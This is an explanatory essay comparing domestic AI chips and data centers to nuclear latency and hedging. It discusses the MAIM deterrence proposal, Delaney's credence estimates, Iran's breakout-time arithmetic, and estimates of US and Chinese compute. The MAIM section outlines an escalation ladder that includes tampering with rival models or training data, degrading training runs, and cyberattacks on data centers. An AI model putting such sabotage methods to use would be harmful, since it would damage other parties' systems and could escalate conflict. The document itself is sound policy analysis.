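# Domestic AI computing capacity as a latent option to build superintelligence

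## Why chips and data centers built for the economy can alarm a rival

Domestic AI computing capacity consists of the specialized AI chips, data centers and chip factories within a country's borders. Companies and governments build most of it for ordinary reasons, such as selling cloud services, running chatbots and coding assistants, or keeping a valuable industry at home. The same equipment could also serve a concentrated attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

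A government can sincerely renounce a superintelligence project while it and the companies under its laws still own almost everything the project would need. Rivals can count the data centers but cannot know what the government will decide next year, so a prudent defense ministry plans for either decision. Nuclear strategists face the same difficulty with civilian uranium plants, which can give a state latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly because the means already exist for other purposes. Latent capacity in AI would let a state attempt a dash, a rapid, concentrated push to reach superintelligence before anyone could respond.

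### What the machines do

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Engineers count these operations in FLOP and compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format developers commonly use for AI. At that rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (10^15 FLOP per second × 100,000 chips × 8.64 million seconds), though real projects run well below it. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations they perform.

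A data center is one or more buildings that supply thousands of chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Training uses these chips to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, which takes a great many chips weeks or months for the largest models. Inference uses them to run the finished model to answer customers. Many chips can do both, so a data center that serves office workers this month could help train a new model the next.

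A new semiconductor factory, or fab, adds nothing to a country's compute until its chips reach a data center, but it affects the country's chip supply in later years and whether a foreign government could cut that supply off. Fabs in Taiwan make a large share of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims Taiwan.

### How a small lead might grow large

Chips and data centers built for the economy can alarm a rival because AI systems might take over AI research itself, which could cause sudden jumps in progress. If AI progress were steady, this computing capacity would not worry a rival much.

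Researchers distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which the paper calls a theoretical possibility for now, would go beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since.

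Staff at an AI laboratory today write code, design experiments, train a model, study the results and try again. If a model could do each of those jobs as well as a good researcher, its owner could run thousands of copies day and night. The copies would find ways to make the next model a better researcher, or one that needs less computing power, so that the same chips could run more copies. The improved model would then do the same for its successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an intelligence recursion, and reserves the term for fully autonomous research and development, as distinct from the present practice in which AI helps human researchers.

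This cycle needs chips both to run the copies and to run the experiments they design. A country with a large stock of compute, whatever it bought the compute for, could run more AI researchers than a country with a small one.

People disagree about how fast the cycle would run. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to their critics, that most projections have recursion leading to superintelligence in months to years. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that it could take days to weeks. Sceptics doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. One of their better arguments, reported by Rendall and colleagues, is that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. That argument applies more to the consequences of superintelligence than to the research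 cycle, which happens mostly inside computers. Still, the experiments take time, and better algorithms do not remove the need to build power plants.

The prospect is bad for a rival government even at moderate odds. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Rendall and colleagues cite the opposing view of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. A government that leans toward Fearon's view would still have to consider how confident it was in that view.

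### The proposal of March 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues based a three-part strategy on that fear: deterrence among the great powers, nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, by which they mean using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

The deterrence part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy has drawn most of the attention. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. This deterrence relies on prevention, so it needs no second strike. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the regime already exists in outline, because data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide,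 and because no great power would let another pursue a monopoly without responding.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, starting with espionage to learn what a rival is training and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model, its training data or the fabs that make the chips, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, a state may turn to open cyberattacks on the cooling systems of data centers or on nearby power plants. The next step is physical strikes on the data centers, and the last is wider hostilities not directed at AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out the ladder in advance, so that a rival hit by one of the lower steps can recognize it as a warning. They also recommend remote sites for data centers and some form of inspection.

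MAIM's proponents supply so much structure because they expect sabotage in any case, and without that structure it would come early and be based on poor information. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point in reply to critics who blame MAIM for the danger of escalation. They say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM tries to bring order to it.

Nonproliferation is modeled more directly on nuclear practice. In a TIME article that accompanied the paper, the three authors asked the United States to treat AI chips "more like uranium", with strict records of where each shipment goes, limits on what the most powerful chips may do, and federal power to shut down smuggling routes.

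### The advice to make chips at home

In the competitiveness chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues urge heavy investment in American chip fabs, the recommendation that matters most for latent capacity. They argue that once AI agents can do much of the work that people do, a country's stock of chips begins to act like a labor force, and a government with money can in effect buy workers. Yet the United States depends on Taiwan for these chips, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could stop the supply. They say chip manufacturing should be taken as seriously as uranium enrichment was in the Manhattan Project, which paid for enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as well as weapon design at Los Alamos.

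Comparing fabs to Oak Ridge makes a good case for spending on them, but it could also alarm a rival. Oak Ridge had no customers and existed to make the fuel for a bomb, and it took well over half of the Manhattan Project's money. A foreign intelligence service that understood Oak Ridge in 1944 would have had little doubt about American intentions. If chips resemble uranium, as the nonproliferation chapter has it, and fabs resemble Oak Ridge, then a rival that accepts both comparisons has grounds to see a national fab program as the first stage of a dash to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss at length how states might react to a rival's superintelligence project, but say little about how they might react to the fabs.

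A defender of the proposal could answer that MAIM ties disruption to a state's conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would be warranted when a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. A fab in Ohio doesn't do this, and neither does a data center that recommends films. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable uses so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. They also treat chipmaking as an outlet for rivalry, where great powers can compete hard while the threat of sabotage holds them back from superintelligence.

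That answer holds only to the extent that outsiders can see what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives a hypothetical example of how it could fail. American analysts notice that China is stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead toward superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates. No one in the example has to be stupid or malicious, because the stockpile would look the same whether it was meant for cloud computing or superintelligence.

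Domestic chipmaking raises a further difficulty because it narrows the rival's options. Among the weaknesses that make sabotage feasible, Hendrycks and Khoja list the supply chains for the best AI hardware, which are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. The competitiveness chapter is a plan to fix that weakness. A Chinese planner who counts on a blockade of Taiwan to slow an American dash to superintelligence would expect it to be less effective with each new American fab. He could still target the fab, since fabs appear on the escalation ladder, but sabotaging a factory on American soil is a graver act than stopping ships in the Taiwan Strait. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that dependence on Taiwan is itself a reason the two powers might fight, and that a United States with its own supply would have less at stake there. Which effect is larger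 probably depends on how near superintelligence seems at the time.

An alarmed rival would not necessarily attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", though they think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war if the other side's AIs were clearly improving themselves explosively. Construction alone would more likely bring milder responses, such as spying more closely, preparing sabotage tools for later use and starting a matching building program. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy or prepare sabotage.

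### Whether the threat of sabotage would hold

All of this assumes that states would deter one another in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which many analysts doubt. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the argument in its most testable form in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China must decide whether to interfere, and he assigns a probability to each step.

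| Premise | Delaney's credence | A reason he gives for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize China's nuclear weapons |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% | China will fear retaliation, and no clear line tells it when to act |
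| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | Work could continue in hardened or dispersed sites, and Washington may think China is bluffing |

He uses "almost totally disempowered" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. Multiplying the three credences gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, so he puts the chance that this dynamic will slow AI development by six months or more at about a quarter. The multiplication is valid even if the premises influence one another, because he states each credence assuming the earlier premises hold. The result is sensitive to these estimates, though, since raising each credence by ten points would give 39% and lowering each by ten points would give 15%.

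The second premise also counts only attacks that happen. If a credible threat kept Washington from ever racing, China would not have to strike and deterrence would have fully succeeded, yet this outcome would not meet Delaney's definition. He partly acknowledges this when he says the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and then to yield. His one-in-four estimate is therefore better read as the chance of a confrontation that ends in American restraint than as the chance that deterrence works.

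One of Delaney's reasons for doubt is that the United States could add compute and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step gave China an occasion to intervene. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognize the act that calls for a response. Delaney also gives the counterargument that Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, and the uncertainty still restrains it. That seems right for a single provocative flight but less convincing for a data center that grows by a few percent each month, because a rival who tolerated last month's growth has to explain why this month's is different.

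Other proposals would stop relying mainly on the threat of sabotage for stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, and Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and assurance. Latent capacity complicates these alternatives too, because an assurance is less convincing from a state that could quickly reverse it.

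Delaney leaves open whether a MAIM regime, if one formed, would last for years or whether some country would attempt a secret breakout by turning its existing capacity to a dash. It is also unclear how much of the nuclear thinking about latency applies to chips that are already earning money, how long a dash would take, and whether electricity, chip supply or construction would slow it down. Another open question is what outsiders could examine to tell commerce from preparation, and whether a data center's location and level of protection would help them do so. It is also uncertain when a national compute program becomes hedging, which means deliberately keeping an option that the state does not use. When one country owns capacity on another's soil, it is unclear which of them holds the option. Export controls may slow China's progress toward superintelligence while giving it a reason to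 act before the gap widens. If most great powers acquire the means for a dash, they could become more careful with one another or quicker to strike.

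## Latency, hedging and breakout time in nuclear strategy

An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make uranium for bombs. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90%. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed, raise the share a little at a time, and the same machines can enrich uranium for either use. The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel. A reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or in weapons.

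The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets states without nuclear weapons own both kinds of plant if they promise not to make or acquire such weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. According to Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), the treaty does not ban these plants because many governments would give up weapons only if they could keep the means to build them in an emergency. Members may also withdraw at ninety days' notice. The treaty promises them civilian nuclear technology, and *Latency* (2022), a book chapter on the treaty's effects, argues that membership makes them more able to build a weapon quickly.

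### Latency as a length of time

The usual definition of nuclear latency comes from the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) defines it as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, given its existing technology. Sagan distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, the ability to eventually build a bomb without foreign help. He notes that no nuclear power has done so, since even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on foreign scientists.

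Earlier researchers had confused the two ideas and so counted too many latent states. In the 1980s, Stephen Meyer scored countries on ten indicators, including steel production, electricity supply and nitric acid. He could not measure expertise in explosives and electronics directly, so he used the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions instead. Meyer found 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the index, assumed that any country could buy uranium, and found 48 in 1992. In a later version by other researchers, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher for latency in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a nuclear device in 2006.

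Sagan proposes looking first at the plants that make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012, with the process each one used, its purpose and whether a government may have built it in secret. An earlier version listed 241 plants in 31 countries, and only ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. This is a much better measure than radios, but it still includes countries with little capacity to make fissile material. About 40% of the 241 plants were laboratory-sized, and Yugoslavia was included for plants that could separate only small amounts of plutonium.

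A state with such a plant still has to make the weapon. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated in 1977 that nine countries with ready access to fissile material, including Japan, could build and test a bomb within a year. They estimated four years for countries that had a reactor but no fissile material outside its fuel, and at least six for all others. Robert Harney and colleagues later broke the job into 196 tasks and estimated that a state starting with uranium ore concentrate would need about six and a half years at a normal pace, or five in a crash program. Even a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need about four.

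Sagan objects that both teams took their timings from American experience. Their estimates would be too short if a new nuclear state lacked American competence, and too long if it skipped American standards of testing and safety. Politics also affects how long a program takes. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser gave his bomb program little money, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. In Iraq, officials exaggerated their progress out of fear of Saddam Hussein, yet inspectors discovered after the 1991 war that the country was much closer to a bomb than the CIA had thought. Sagan concludes that no general measure of latency will work, because two states that start from the same technology can take very different amounts of time to build a bomb.

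Writers also disagree about whether the definition of latency should include intent. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, treats latency as capability alone and defines hedging as "nuclear latency plus intent". Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capability that a state accumulates with no plan for a weapons option, so a state stops being latent once it begins to hedge. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a thesis on measurement, includes a state's motives in its estimate of how long the state would take to build a weapon. Eisenstadt's usage suits an outside observer best, since an outsider can count a state's nuclear facilities long before learning anything reliable about its motives.

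### Hedging as a choice

Ariel Levite, later a senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the standard account of nuclear hedging, *Never Say Never Again*, in 2002. He asked why the dozens of nuclear powers that people feared in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many states had settled on a middle course "between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". A hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly with its own technology, which for Levite could mean anything from several weeks to a few years. A government can gain influence from appearing to have this option even if its engineers know it is unreliable.

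In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, describes four ways a state can pursue nuclear weapons. It can hedge, sprint for them openly, hide its program, or pursue them under the protection of a great power willing to tolerate the effort. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, classifies hedgers by what holds them back.

| Type of hedger | Why it stops short | What might move it to build | Narang's examples |
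|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | It sees no present need for a weapon | A serious threat, probably far in the future | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance | It relies on a powerful ally | Fear that the ally will abandon it | Japan, Germany |
| Hard | Its leaders have not agreed at home to go ahead | A domestic political consensus | Sweden, Switzerland |

The examples are from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. The Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb* describes a hard hedger's position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". A worried neighbor can use the types to decide where to look for warnings. With an insurance hedger, a change in the ally's policy may matter more than a new centrifuge hall, while with a hard hedger the neighbor would follow the debate in that country's cabinet and parliament.

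Levite and Dalton define a threshold state, the far end of hedging, as one that could acquire at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They compare the whole progression to climbing a mountain. Casual walkers and climbers bound for the summit look alike on the lower slopes, but the climbers have to buy special gear higher up, which gives an observer some evidence of their goal.

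Observers tend to infer too much about a state's intentions from its nuclear activity. Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence estimates often ascribed an intention to build weapons to states that had little or no desire for them. Analysts had not seriously considered other explanations, even for activity that looked military. He adds that nuclear programs take a long time to mature, which gives outsiders time to find out what drives them and a chance to influence the outcome.

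### Breakout, open and secret

In Eisenstadt's glossary, breakout occurs when a state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT produces enough weapons-grade material to build a bomb. Breakout time is how long the state would take to make enough material for one device, working openly in the plants it has declared to inspectors. The usual figure leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon.

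In an open breakout, a state either misuses its declared plants or withdraws from the treaty first. Eisenstadt counts North Korea as the only treaty member that has done this. A secret breakout, or sneak-out, uses undeclared sites. Iran tried this from 1999 to 2003, and perhaps until 2009. Libya, Iraq, Syria and North Korea also tried it, and all were caught before they succeeded. In a creep-out, a state gradually increases its stock at inspected plants so that it could later finish quickly in the open or divert the material to a hidden site.

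Eisenstadt would widen the definition of breakout to include ambiguous steps, such as moving highly enriched uranium to a place without inspectors. He fears that by the time a state starts making bomb parts, it will be too late to respond. His fear is reasonable for a country that has already broken the rules, as Iran has, but applying the wider definition to every country would encourage the overly alarmed judgments that Levite describes.

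Levite and Dalton presume that a secret breakout would take longer than an open one, although they think nobody could rigorously estimate the difference while it was happening. The secret route can still be more dangerous, because other states care about the response window, the time they have to detect a breakout and act before it succeeds. If they discover a two-year secret program in its last month, they have at most a month to act.

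### The uranium calculation

The arithmetic for an open breakout starts from the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out a state making a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). Levite and Dalton give the uranium figure as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but the formal definition counts only the uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, the state therefore needs 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 kg of uranium.

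An enrichment plant takes in feed (F) and sends out a smaller amount of richer product (P) and a large amount of depleted waste, or tails (T). Let x stand for the share of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears on the way:

F = P × (x_P − x_T) ÷ (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P

With natural uranium as feed (0.711%) and tails at 0.3%, making 27.8 kg of 90% uranium takes about 6,060 kg of feed and leaves about 6,030 kg of tails.

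Engineers measure the effort of sorting the atoms in separative work units (SWU). They assign each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on its enrichment, and subtract the value of what goes in from the value of what comes out:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium. Multiplying these by the unrounded weights gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU for one significant quantity.

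The same formula shows how much of the job remains if the state starts from uranium it has already enriched for some other purpose:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none |
| 3.67%, typical of reactor fuel | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% |
| 20%, used in some research reactors | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 90% |
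| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% |

Enriching uranium to 3.67%, enough for a power station, removes most of the unwanted uranium-238, even though the percentage sounds low. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. The ratio falls to about 26 to one at 3.67%, four to one at 20%, and one to nine at 90%.

A state with plenty of 60% uranium could break out faster than the table's last row suggests. The table assumes that operators keep enriching until the tails contain only 0.3% uranium-235, which saves material but takes longer. If they stopped at 20%, they would need about 49 kg of 60% uranium instead of 42, but only about 62 SWU.

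### How the 2015 Iran deal bought a year

Iran's secret work became public in 2002, and according to Eisenstadt it largely halted its weapons program in October 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq. It kept enriching uranium, partly in secret, and adopted a hedging strategy after another exposure in 2009. By 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, about 10,000 of them enriching, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Its main centrifuge, the IR-1, is an old design that does about 0.9 SWU a year. Ten thousand IR-1s would do 9,000 SWU a year, so they would take about two and a half months to do the 1,920 SWU in the second row of the table. The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months.

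In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, and limited both Iran's enrichment capacity and its stockpile of enriched uranium. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. For fifteen years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at that level.

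Those 300 kg contain about 203 kg of uranium, little more than a quarter of the 740 kg needed for one significant quantity. Iran would have to start from natural uranium for the rest. Enriching the permitted stock has already taken about 940 SWU, so some 4,420 SWU would remain. With 5,060 centrifuges each doing 0.9 SWU a year, or about 4,550 SWU in total, that would take a little under twelve months.

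The limits on centrifuges and on low-enriched uranium would each have achieved much less alone. With 5,060 centrifuges and a large stock of low-enriched uranium, breakout would take about five months. With the small stock and 10,000 centrifuges, it would take about six. These estimates leave out the stored centrifuges that Iran could bring back into use, which would shorten the time, and the delay in reconnecting them, which would lengthen it.

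A year of breakout time is most useful if inspectors detect the breakout on the first day. The IAEA generally aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and within a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The JCPOA went further by giving inspectors daily access, on request, to the enrichment plant at Natanz. To guard against a secret breakout, it let them monitor the production of centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore, and it set up a procedure to settle disputes over access to suspicious sites within 24 days. It also banned some kinds of work on bomb design, though Eisenstadt doubts that inspectors could have verified that ban.

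President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that the one-year breakout time could fall almost to zero once the main limits expired. It fell much sooner, after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and Iran began exceeding one limit after another in July 2019. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% in June 2025, enough for about ten significant quantities by the figures in the table.

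With the 5,060 old centrifuges the deal had allowed, Iran would have needed about ten days to do the last 126 SWU of enrichment for a first bomb, so its stockpile alone had eliminated nearly all of the one-year breakout time. Iran had also installed thousands of faster machines. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that breakout would take about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. Iran could then have finished a breakout between monthly inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, outsiders could no longer be sure how many centrifuges worked or where the stockpile was, and breakout time cannot be calculated without knowing both.

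Iran's breakout time of 12 days covered only the production of fissile material for a bomb. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several more months to produce an actual weapon. Levite and Dalton think that timing only the fissile material can badly mislead. They list four other things a state needs: a working warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, armed forces able to deploy it, and a political strategy for holding the option and then using it. Analysts concentrate on the material because it is the easiest part to measure, and no international body has a mandate to inspect the rest. Tracking the material still makes sense as a warning, because enrichment, unlike bomb design, takes large plants that outsiders have some chance of finding.

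### Japan, which may or may not be hedging

Japan has more of the technology needed to build nuclear weapons than any other state without them. It has enriched uranium and reprocessed spent fuel for decades, and it owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The part stored in Japan, a little under 9 tonnes, is roughly a thousand significant quantities. Nearly all of it came from power reactors, which makes a bomb harder, but not impossible, to design.

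Japan is also among the most closely inspected countries, and the IAEA has regularly concluded that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Since 1967 Japanese governments have held to three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or let others bring them in. Levite and Dalton see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, though they note that the government is now reviewing the principles.

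Even the time Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon is disputed. Outside observers often say six months to a year, and Wohlstetter's team estimated one year in 1977. According to Sagan, an internal Japanese government study written after North Korea's 2006 test reportedly estimated three to five years. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what Japan would build. The Japanese officials assumed a warhead small enough for a missile and allowed time for a new breeder reactor and a larger reprocessing plant. A single crude device would require none of these, though it is unclear how Japan would use one.

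Whether Japan hedges depends on how much weight one gives its officials' statements. A 1969 foreign ministry planning paper, public since 1994, recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, said that commercial reactors were worth keeping because they would let Japan produce a warhead quickly, which he called a tacit deterrent. Both statements fit Narang's label of insurance hedger, since a country that relies on an American security guarantee has a reason to prepare for losing it.

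However, Japan had almost no domestic oil or gas, so it had an obvious civilian reason to reprocess spent fuel, and a planning paper and an interview do not amount to a national strategy. Levite's 2002 definition makes the question harder, because under it a state that only appears to keep the option open is also a hedger. Japan has appeared to keep it open for half a century, whatever its cabinets intended.

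Nuclear ambivalence, a term Sagan takes from the political scientist Itty Abraham, may describe Japan better than either label. It applies when the government itself is undecided or divided, whereas nuclear ambiguity means that outsiders do not know what a government wants. If Japan is ambivalent, better intelligence would not settle the argument, since there may be no hidden decision to find.

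## What makes up latent capacity in AI, and where the nuclear comparison fails

Sagan advised analysts of nuclear latency to begin with the plants that make fissile material, since no state can build a bomb without it. Analysts of AI have no such obvious starting point, because a rapid effort to build superintelligence would draw on chips already running in data centers, factories that can make more of them, researchers who know how to train large models, and the models and methods they have already produced. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how governments could control the chips and protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for getting more out of the same chips).

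### Chips, people and models that a government could redirect

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch guesses that about 16 million of these were running, assuming data centers take three months to install new chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million. Google owns about 5 million, and Google DeepMind may use a little under half of those. The four developers therefore used about 6 million of the 16 million.

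Cloud companies rent out much of the remainder. Google and Meta also use many chips to choose advertisements and videos, although the relative size of these uses is unclear, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available for commercial rent. The estimate excludes sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business, and chips set aside for the leading American laboratories.

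A government that wanted to dash for superintelligence could outbid the customers who rent these chips, or order the cloud companies to drop those customers. It could start with a small share of the chips, since the 100,000 H100s in the first section's example are less than 1% of those in operation. Using scattered chips for one enormous training run would require new connections between them and perhaps new power supplies. Running thousands of automated researchers would be easier, since each copy needs only a small group of chips.

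Skilled people are much scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), counts the elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. A government could gather them into one project within weeks if they agreed, but some might refuse. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses a 2026 open letter in which employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Neither superpower has all the talent. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised investors in January 2025, had never left China to study or work.

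Finished models are the quickest part of latent capacity to redirect, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them at almost no cost. Outsiders may also not know about the best ones. Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in January 2026, began using it internally in February and released a preview in April, and it has said it has better models in-house, according to the newsletter Noahpinion. A rival who judges American capacity by the models on sale is therefore using information several months old.

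### Factories that a government would have to build

A country without advanced fabs needs years to build them. An AI chip needs a processor made with the most advanced methods, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor) and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. A shortage of any one limits how many chips designers can finish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each the leading chip designers consume.

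China is short of both advanced processors and memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments block their sale to China. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is making in 2026 use Chinese memory, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

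80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That is a fair comparison of the two countries' companies, but it is misleading about what each country can make on its own territory, because American chip designers depend heavily on fabs in Taiwan. In a long crisis over Taiwan, the United States would have a large stock of chips but much less ability to replace or add to them.

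### Counting the installed chips

No government publishes a count of its country's AI chips, so every figure is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company earnings, analysts' reports and press coverage. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and the estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a compact number format) by the H100's. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Real performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

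Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the Chinese holdings at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents. These counts exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

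In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where chips had ended up. It found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself.

The origin of the 16 to 1 ratio is less certain. 80,000 Hours gives it as the American advantage in AI computing power, while *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes it to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as an advantage in training compute. If Heffernan is right, the ratio compares how much computing each country's developers use to train their models, which can differ considerably from how many chips each country has.

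| What the estimate covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies owned at the end of 2025 | about 14 million H100-equivalents (five companies) | about 1.2 million | about 12 to 1 |
| The same, with the median estimate of smuggled chips | about 14 million | about 1.8 million | about 8 to 1 |
| Where chips ended up, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% of world supply | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
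| Compute for training, as Heffernan reports it | no total | no total | about 16 to 1 |

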